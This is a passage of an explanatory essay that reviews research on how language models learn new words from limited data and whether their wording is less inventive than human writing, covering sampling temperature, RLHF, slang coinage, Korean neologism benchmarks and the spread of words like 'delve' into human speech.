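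*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) found this pattern in models trained on transcripts from cameras that children wore at home. The table gives results for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The word similarity score is a correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the other tests, guessing would give 50%.

| | One family (average) | All 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 142,000 | 2.84 million |
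| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| Word similarity | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Properties of invented words | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| World knowledge | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Grammar scores improved clearly with more data, word similarity scores improved but stayed very low, and scores on the last two tests hardly changed. The test with invented words is the closest to learning a new expression. For instance, it checks whether a model infers that a wug can bark after reading that a wug is a dog. The small models could not do this at all.

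The type of text matters as well as the amount. When Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million tokens of simple dialogues written by GPT-4, all four scores rose steadily. They suggest that conversations at home may be too narrow to teach much about the wider world. In a follow-up study with more recordings, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), Feng and Frank found that home conversations were generally better for learning grammar, while the artificial dialogues were often better for word similarity.

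Feng and Frank also trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every model predicted speech from its own home better than speech from other homes. Almost 95% of this advantage came from the about 6% of tested words that were missing from the model's training text. These words included names, household expressions and transcription errors. The models' grammar scores differed little from one home to another.

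### Is the comparison fair?

Counting words leaves out much of what a child learns from. The children in the chromium experiment could look at the objects and act on the request, while a model trained on a transcript would have only the sentence. Children can also ask what a word means. What they learn about an object affects how long they remember its name. In an experiment by Booth that Wojcik describes, three-year-olds still understood new words after 6 to 15 days only if they had learned what the objects could cause to happen. Feng and Frank suggest social and sensory information as a possible reason children need fewer words, but their experiments don't test this.

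This objection explains part of the gap. A model trained only on text still needs more text than a person does, though this may be because it has nothing else to learn from.

Children also start with brains shaped by millions of years of evolution, whereas GPT-2 starts training with random weights. It may therefore be fairer to compare all of a model's training with evolution and childhood together. Nobody can express evolution's contribution as a number of words, so this comparison gives no new ratio. Evolution might have made children quick to assume that a new noun names an object, for instance, but people still have to learn what a new word such as "doomscrolling" means.

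Qwen3's training text also covers far more than a three-year-old learns, including many languages, programming, law and medicine. Much of the 500,000-fold gap reflects this breadth. Frank's experiment controls for it by giving the models about as many words as a child hears, on the same everyday subjects, and children still do better.

### Learning from the prompt

The training experiments above all taught models by changing their weights. A model can also learn a word from its input, where a single example may be enough. Even old models could use one definition of an invented word in the WINODICT test, and newer ones can work out much of what a passage of nonsense words means without any definitions.

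One might reply that models acquired this skill only by reading trillions of words. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, show that at least a basic version takes much less. They trained small models from scratch on two corpora of 5.8 and 7.8 million tokens, one of speech to children and the other a mixture of simple texts and conversations. During part of the training, a model read five sentences that used the same rare word, with a blank symbol in its place:

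- "Susie learned to ___ last winter"
- "I saw Susie ___ fast down the snowy mountain"

The symbol was the same for every word, so the model couldn't store a meaning for it. To predict the later sentences well, it had to infer the meaning from the earlier ones. In the test, the model received four example sentences for each of four new words and had to match another sentence to the right word. Guessing would score 25%. The small models scored 72% and 77% on the two corpora, and Llama-3 8B, which had trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78%.

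The test is fairly easy, since a sentence about snow is likely to belong with other sentences about winter whatever the missing word means. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Llama, which saw an invented word such as "dax" and could have been misled by its form. But the result shows that a model can learn to use a few examples in its input after training on no more language than a small child hears in about a year.

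In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why learning in the weights is less flexible. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be able to say whom Plato taught but not who taught Aristotle. It can answer both questions if the sentence is in its input. Training mainly strengthens what the model needed to predict the text, so other implications of the text may be hard to recall later.

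Lampinen and colleagues gave models the relevant training examples again as input, and the models then correctly answered many of the questions they had previously failed. The researchers selected the right examples for the models, whereas a real system has to find them itself and faces the same difficulties as web search.

The argument from sample efficiency therefore applies only to learning in the weights, and only for expressions that appear rarely in the training text. It gives no reason to expect a model to fail when a user supplies a few informative examples. The model's remaining disadvantage is that it keeps nothing from the prompt once the conversation ends, unless software saves it, whereas some of the three-year-olds in Vlach and Sandhofer's experiment still knew their new word a month later.

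## Is model writing less inventive than human writing?

Understanding a word like "doomscrolling" is different from inventing one. Critics often say that language models write in stock phrases and seldom invent anything. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't mean it must choose the most predictable one, though this is a common explanation for the stock phrases. A perfect predictor would write as inventively as people do.

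### What a perfect predictor would write

Imagine a model that has learned the exact probability of every possible next token in the kind of text its training data came from. The probability that it writes a particular document of n tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) = P(w₁ … wₙ)

The right-hand side is the probability that a new human document from the same sources would consist of exactly those tokens. If software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, odd metaphors and coinages will therefore appear about as often as they do in new human documents, although the model would rarely coin the same words that people coin after its training cutoff.

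A model that writes more conventionally than people must depart from this ideal somehow. Its estimates for rare continuations may be poor, the software may avoid improbable tokens, or post-training may have changed the probabilities.

Poor probability estimates can make a model's writing either less or more inventive than human writing. The model may give too little probability to words it has rarely seen, but it may give some probability to strings that nobody would write. It may also repeat long passages memorised from its training text more often than new human documents do.

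### How cautious sampling removes rare words

Software can make a model's output more or less predictable with a setting called *temperature*. If a token has probability p(i) and the temperature is T, the software draws it with probability

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely.

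Suppose a model allows only three single-token continuations of "I spent the whole evening", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and divides each square by their sum, which is 0.81 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.8182.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reading" | 90% | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| "scrolling" | 9% | 1.0% | 22.2% |
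| "doomscrolling" | 1% | 0.012% | 7.4% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of "doomscrolling" from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. Across texts with 1,000 such choices each, the model would pick the rarest option about ten times per text at a temperature of 1, but only about once in every eight texts at 0.5.

Another common method, *top-p sampling*, keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. If the total is 95%, "reading" and "scrolling" reach that total, so "doomscrolling" cannot be chosen.

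Developers have good reason for this caution, because improbable tokens include mistakes as well as inventive choices, and raising the temperature makes both more common. Several current models don't let users change the temperature, as Kim and colleagues found when they ran the KoAGE tests.

### Counting sequences that are new

*N-gram novelty* is the share of a text's word or token sequences of a given length that do not occur in a reference corpus. Merrill and colleagues measured it against the Pile for human documents and for text from the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile and had no post-training. Each model generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens.

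At a temperature of 1, 8% of the two-token sequences from the largest Pythia model were missing from the Pile, compared with 5% of those in the human documents. The pattern reversed at about four tokens, and among ten-token sequences, 93% of the model's and 98% of the human ones were missing. One caption in the paper swaps these directions, but the figures and abstract agree on the ones given here.

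The model's extra novelty in short sequences may come partly from odd pairings that a person would not write. Some of its longer matches were pieces of software licences and standard computer code. One 64-token sequence from a licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. The human documents came from Reddit and scientific papers, where such text is presumably rare, so part of the gap in long sequences may reflect the type of document rather than the writer's inventiveness.

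The effect of sampling is clearer because Merrill and colleagues could change the temperature without changing the model. The last column below shows the average length of the longest sequence that ends at a given point and also occurs in the Pile.

| | Ten-token sequences missing from the Pile | Average longest match, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 4.7 |
| Pythia, temperature 1 | 93% | 6.2 |
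| Pythia, temperature 0.5 | 71% | 14.2 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widened the gap between model and human writing from 5 percentage points to 27. At a temperature of 1.1, the average longest match was 4.3 tokens, slightly shorter than in human text. Temperature alone can therefore make a model's output more or less novel than human writing.

Larger models also repeated longer sequences. The average longest match grew from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 6.2 in the largest (12 billion). Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise. These results are from 2024, and the models were modest even then.

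### How post-training could narrow wording

Post-training can have the same effect as a low temperature, but inside the model's weights. In one common form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly and penalise it for moving too far from its original probabilities. Let p(y) be the original probability of an answer y, r(y) its rating and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to

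p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose raters care only about how familiar the wording is, so that r(y) = log p(y), and let β be 1. The new probability is then proportional to the square of the old one, which is the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers. If the three continuations above were complete answers, "doomscrolling" would again fall to about 1 in 8,000, even with the temperature at 1.

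This is only an illustration, since real ratings also depend on accuracy, clarity and sometimes originality. RLHF would narrow a model's wording if raters favoured familiar expressions, and could widen it if they favoured unusual ones.

### What happened to wording after RLHF

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after RLHF using a measure called the Creativity Index. The index adds up a text's L-uniqueness over a range of lengths L. L-uniqueness is the share of the text's words that are not part of any sequence of at least L words also found in a collection of 900 million web documents.

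For example, suppose a ten-word sentence contains a six-word sequence that occurs on the web, and no other match of five words or more. Four of its ten words are outside the match, so its L-uniqueness is 0.4 for L = 5 and L = 6. It has no seven-word match, so its L-uniqueness is 1 for L = 7. The three values add up to 1.8, compared with 3 for a sentence with no matches.

RLHF lowered the index by an average of 30.1% across versions of GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and OLMo, but by only 8.9% when Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches. They suggest that the models had learned a style that people prefer, which made their wording less varied. The smaller drop with paraphrases fits this explanation, since it indicates that content changed less than wording. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

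More recent evidence shows that some models overuse particular words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had several GPT models edit human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. The early models added "delve" far more often than people use it. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for the word, and later models tended to remove it. A company can evidently change which words its models overuse. The study doesn't isolate post-training as the cause, but ordinary text prediction alone would be unlikely to produce such a large excess and then reverse it.

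### How large is the gap with human writers?

Lu and colleagues also compared human writing with text from five models of the time, including ChatGPT. The Creativity Index of the human texts was 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches, an average of 66%. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference.

Changing the top-p setting made no significant difference for ChatGPT either, although it had a large effect on Pythia. Post-training may have already made ChatGPT's improbable tokens so improbable that removing them changed little.

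The human texts were published books, popular poems and famous speeches, so the comparison doesn't show how ChatGPT would do against an ordinary person writing an email. Published writers also differ widely. The index was 35% higher for *The Hunger Games* than for *Twilight*. For GPT-4, whose training data was newer than the web collection, Lu and colleagues used text from other language models as the reference, and human novels scored 30% higher. But that test measures how much GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing, not how much it reuses human text.

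### New wording can be bad wording

A sequence of words can be new because it is inventive or because it makes no sense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge individual expressions in short passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main set came from the *New Yorker*. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. An expression counted as creative only if a writer found it novel, meaningful on its own and suitable in context.

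The writers made 8,618 judgments. Each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that an expression was judged creative. Only about 9% of the judgments on the most n-gram-novel expressions rated them as creative, but this is slightly higher than the overall rate, since about 7% of all judgments called an expression novel.

About a quarter of the expressions that the writers found creative had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here". Each part of that sentence is ordinary, but one writer admired how it showed the narrator's emotional distance. By contrast, GPT-5 described someone saying blessings in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored very high on n-gram novelty but didn't fit its context.

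Saakyan and colleagues found that more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context in the OLMo models' passages, but they found no such relationship in the human passages. This weakness in the models' writing is more specific than a lack of novelty.

In a small test, the odds that a writer judged an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human authors. If 8% of human expressions were judged creative, half the odds would mean about 4% for the models. Each model wrote only five passages, and the margin of error runs from about a quarter of the human odds to almost equal odds. The models also had to write from summaries of other people's stories, whereas the human authors could choose subjects that suited them.

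None of these tests measures the originality of ideas. A mathematician can prove a new theorem using phrases that appear in thousands of papers, such as "let n be an integer" and "it follows that". A poet can express an old idea in words that nobody has combined before. A model could therefore produce new ideas in conventional prose, and counting n-grams would not detect them.

### Inventing slang on request

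Coining a word is a narrower test of inventiveness than writing fiction. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) asked GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to invent slang and compared the results with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. Some prompts gave a meaning from the dictionary, and others left the meaning up to the model.

When free to choose the type of expression, GPT-4o and Llama both strongly favoured new forms over new senses of old words, while the dictionary had a more even mix. GPT-4o's coinages were also more elaborate than human ones. A program that splits words into meaningful parts counted an average of 2.6 parts in GPT-4o's coinages when the model chose the meaning and 2.4 when the prompt supplied it, compared with 2.0 in human coinages. Llama's coinages were simpler, averaging 1.7 parts.

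GPT-4o built compounds from parts closely related to the intended meaning, especially when it had chosen the meaning itself. Human compounds were looser and more playful. When the models reused existing words, the new senses were on average further from the established ones than in human slang, but the distances varied only slightly more than half as much. Human slang included both slight and very large shifts in meaning.

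The subjects differed too. Common themes in the dictionary included sex, money and insults, while GPT-4o tended to invent words for energy, laughter and pleasant surprises. Wu and Sun suggest that post-training steers models away from offensive subjects, but they didn't test this by comparing models before and after post-training.

On some of the measures, GPT-4o's slang was more inventive than people's, which doesn't fit the idea that models are simply less inventive. But the prompts asked for new slang, which encourages a model to make its expressions look new. People usually coin slang for a conversation, and they might not bother to repeat an elaborate expression. The dictionary contains only expressions that someone thought worth recording.

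### Coining words from given parts

The KoAGE benchmark lets researchers compare a model's coinage with a real one for the same meaning. In one of its two coinage tasks, Kim and colleagues gave a model the materials from which Korean speakers had made a word and asked it to coin its own. They used only words the model could not define, so that it was less likely to be recalling the existing word.

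Proprietary models produced the exact human word 37% of the time, and open-weight models did so 11% of the time. Adding a description of the meaning and a fill-in-the-blank sentence raised the proprietary average only to 40%. GPT-5.6 sol did best, matching the human word 63% of the time from the materials alone.

An exact match is a strict standard, because several good words can come from the same parts. Single models used the same word-formation method as people, such as blending or compounding, in 82% of cases. When their words differed from the human ones, the difference was often in the order or length of the parts, or in whether a part came from Korean or English.

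The 82% result shows that models can follow human habits of word formation, but the materials supplied part of the answer. A person given two short nouns will probably put them together, and so will a model. Kim and colleagues describe the task as constrained reconstruction rather than free invention.

### Coining words in a simulated community

In the other KoAGE task, Kim and colleagues recreated the situations in which 25 Korean neologisms had arisen. Four copies of a model played members of a community and discussed each situation over twelve rounds, without being told to coin a word. Afterwards, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a success if at least two gave the same name.

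The communities of models could evidently coin words, but they rarely did so without encouragement. In trials with three models, 8–24% of conversations produced a shared word when the participants were simply left to talk. Giving them personalities and a style of speech raised this to 38–84%. Adding a sentence that listed common ways of forming Korean words raised it to 88–94%.

When a model community did coin a word, it used the same method as the human community in 48% of cases. Abbreviations made up 32% of the names, compared with 16% of the human words and 12% of the words that single models built from given parts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, shorten the expressions they use often.

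The wording of the prompt also affected the result. When the extra sentence mentioned only shortening, 44% of the new names were abbreviations. Because there were only 25 situations and the result depended so much on wording, the 48% figure isn't a general measure of how closely models resemble people. Coining names by a different method also doesn't make models less inventive.

### Phrases that agents invented for each other

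In September 2026, journalists reported that AI agents had coined expressions without being prompted to. Headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) made this sound more mysterious than it was. The company Emergence had placed small groups of agents in eight simulated worlds and let them interact for days or weeks. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how conventions form, discussed the results in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026).

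In Baronchelli's examples, agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another said "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could later harm it. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent used a phrase, others adopted it, and soon they stopped explaining it. Some phrases became patterns for making new ones.

Both examples use ordinary English words in a new way. So does a separate case that Baronchelli describes, in which agents on a shared message board coordinated their work with terms such as "HOLD" and "VETO". An outsider may struggle to interpret these new senses and fixed phrases because the words look familiar.

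Some of the agents' sentences make sense with a little background. Language and Innovation's *The Post-Human Future?* (2026) quotes one about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader who knows that cold hands are reviewers can work out that three reviews improved the paper. Another sentence, "Your spine is the hemorrhage", is still obscure. It may have been clear in its original context, or it may show the problem Saakyan and colleagues found, where a model's unusual wording doesn't fit its context. Baronchelli notes that some of the agents' technical jargon had no clear referent.

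A new phrase can also spread widely without making the writing more inventive overall, because only its first use is inventive. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times.

Phrases can spread this way without an overall plan. In a 2006 model by Baronchelli and colleagues, simple agents met in pairs, proposed names for things and learned from each meeting until they settled on one name. Groups of people later agreed on shared names in a similar experiment. Emergence ran each of its worlds only once, so nobody yet knows how often agents would coin phrases under the same conditions. The study also did not show that the agents had invented a whole language or tried to hide anything.

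### Does ignorance of new words make writing conventional?

Kim and colleagues tested the same models on their knowledge of recent words and on inventive writing, so the Korean results provide a direct check on whether a model that doesn't know recent words necessarily writes conventionally. All figures are percentages.

| | Defined words from after its cutoff | Simulated communities that coined a word |
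|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 86.4 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 1.2 | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.2 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 19.5 | 100.0 |

Newer models coin words much more readily than older ones, but they still can't define most recent words. GPT-5.6 sol always coined a word, although it could define only a fifth of the words from after its training cutoff. Solar Pro 4 could define almost none of the newest words, but its communities coined a word in 79% of cases.

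Recalling an existing expression and coining a new one require different information. A model needs evidence of how people use "angel shot" to recall what it means, but it can coin a phrase for the same purpose with only familiar words and some knowledge of how people combine them. Similarly, a person who has never heard a neighbouring town's slang can still invent plenty of new expressions.

GPT-5.6 sol's communities reproduced the human word in 47% of cases, although the model had failed to define any of those words. Some of the words may be fairly obvious once someone describes the situation. The model may also have stored some of them but been unable to recall their meanings from the words alone.

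The inference is partly true of vocabulary. A model can't deliberately use a recent slang word it doesn't know, so its casual writing may sound a year or two out of date even if its metaphors are fresh. Low sample efficiency could contribute to this. But neither problem prevents a model from coining words, and neither would explain why "delve" became so common in ChatGPT's writing.

### When people pick up a model's words

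Words that models use especially often can also spread to people. Yakura and colleagues looked for this in speech, because a writer can paste in a word from ChatGPT without adopting it. The current version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. A program screened the recordings to select unscripted conversations.

Yakura and colleagues estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed similar trends before its release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the number of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release.

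Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech after its release and 8 became less common. The researchers found no similar change when they repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT had merely picked up an existing trend.

An experiment with 496 people gives more direct evidence that chatbots can influence people's word choice. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

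The effect was about as large as in studies of people picking up words from each other in conversation. But one chatbot talks to millions of people, and if they all adopt the same few words, human speech could become more uniform. The study measured individual words, though, not the overall variety of speech.

The influence doesn't always last. By the final months of the recordings, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its estimated level in science and technology podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models had also stopped using it so often.

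This influence complicates any comparison between model writing and recent human writing. The two become more alike if people adopt the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, and can become less alike if people avoid those words, even if ChatGPT has not become more or less inventive.
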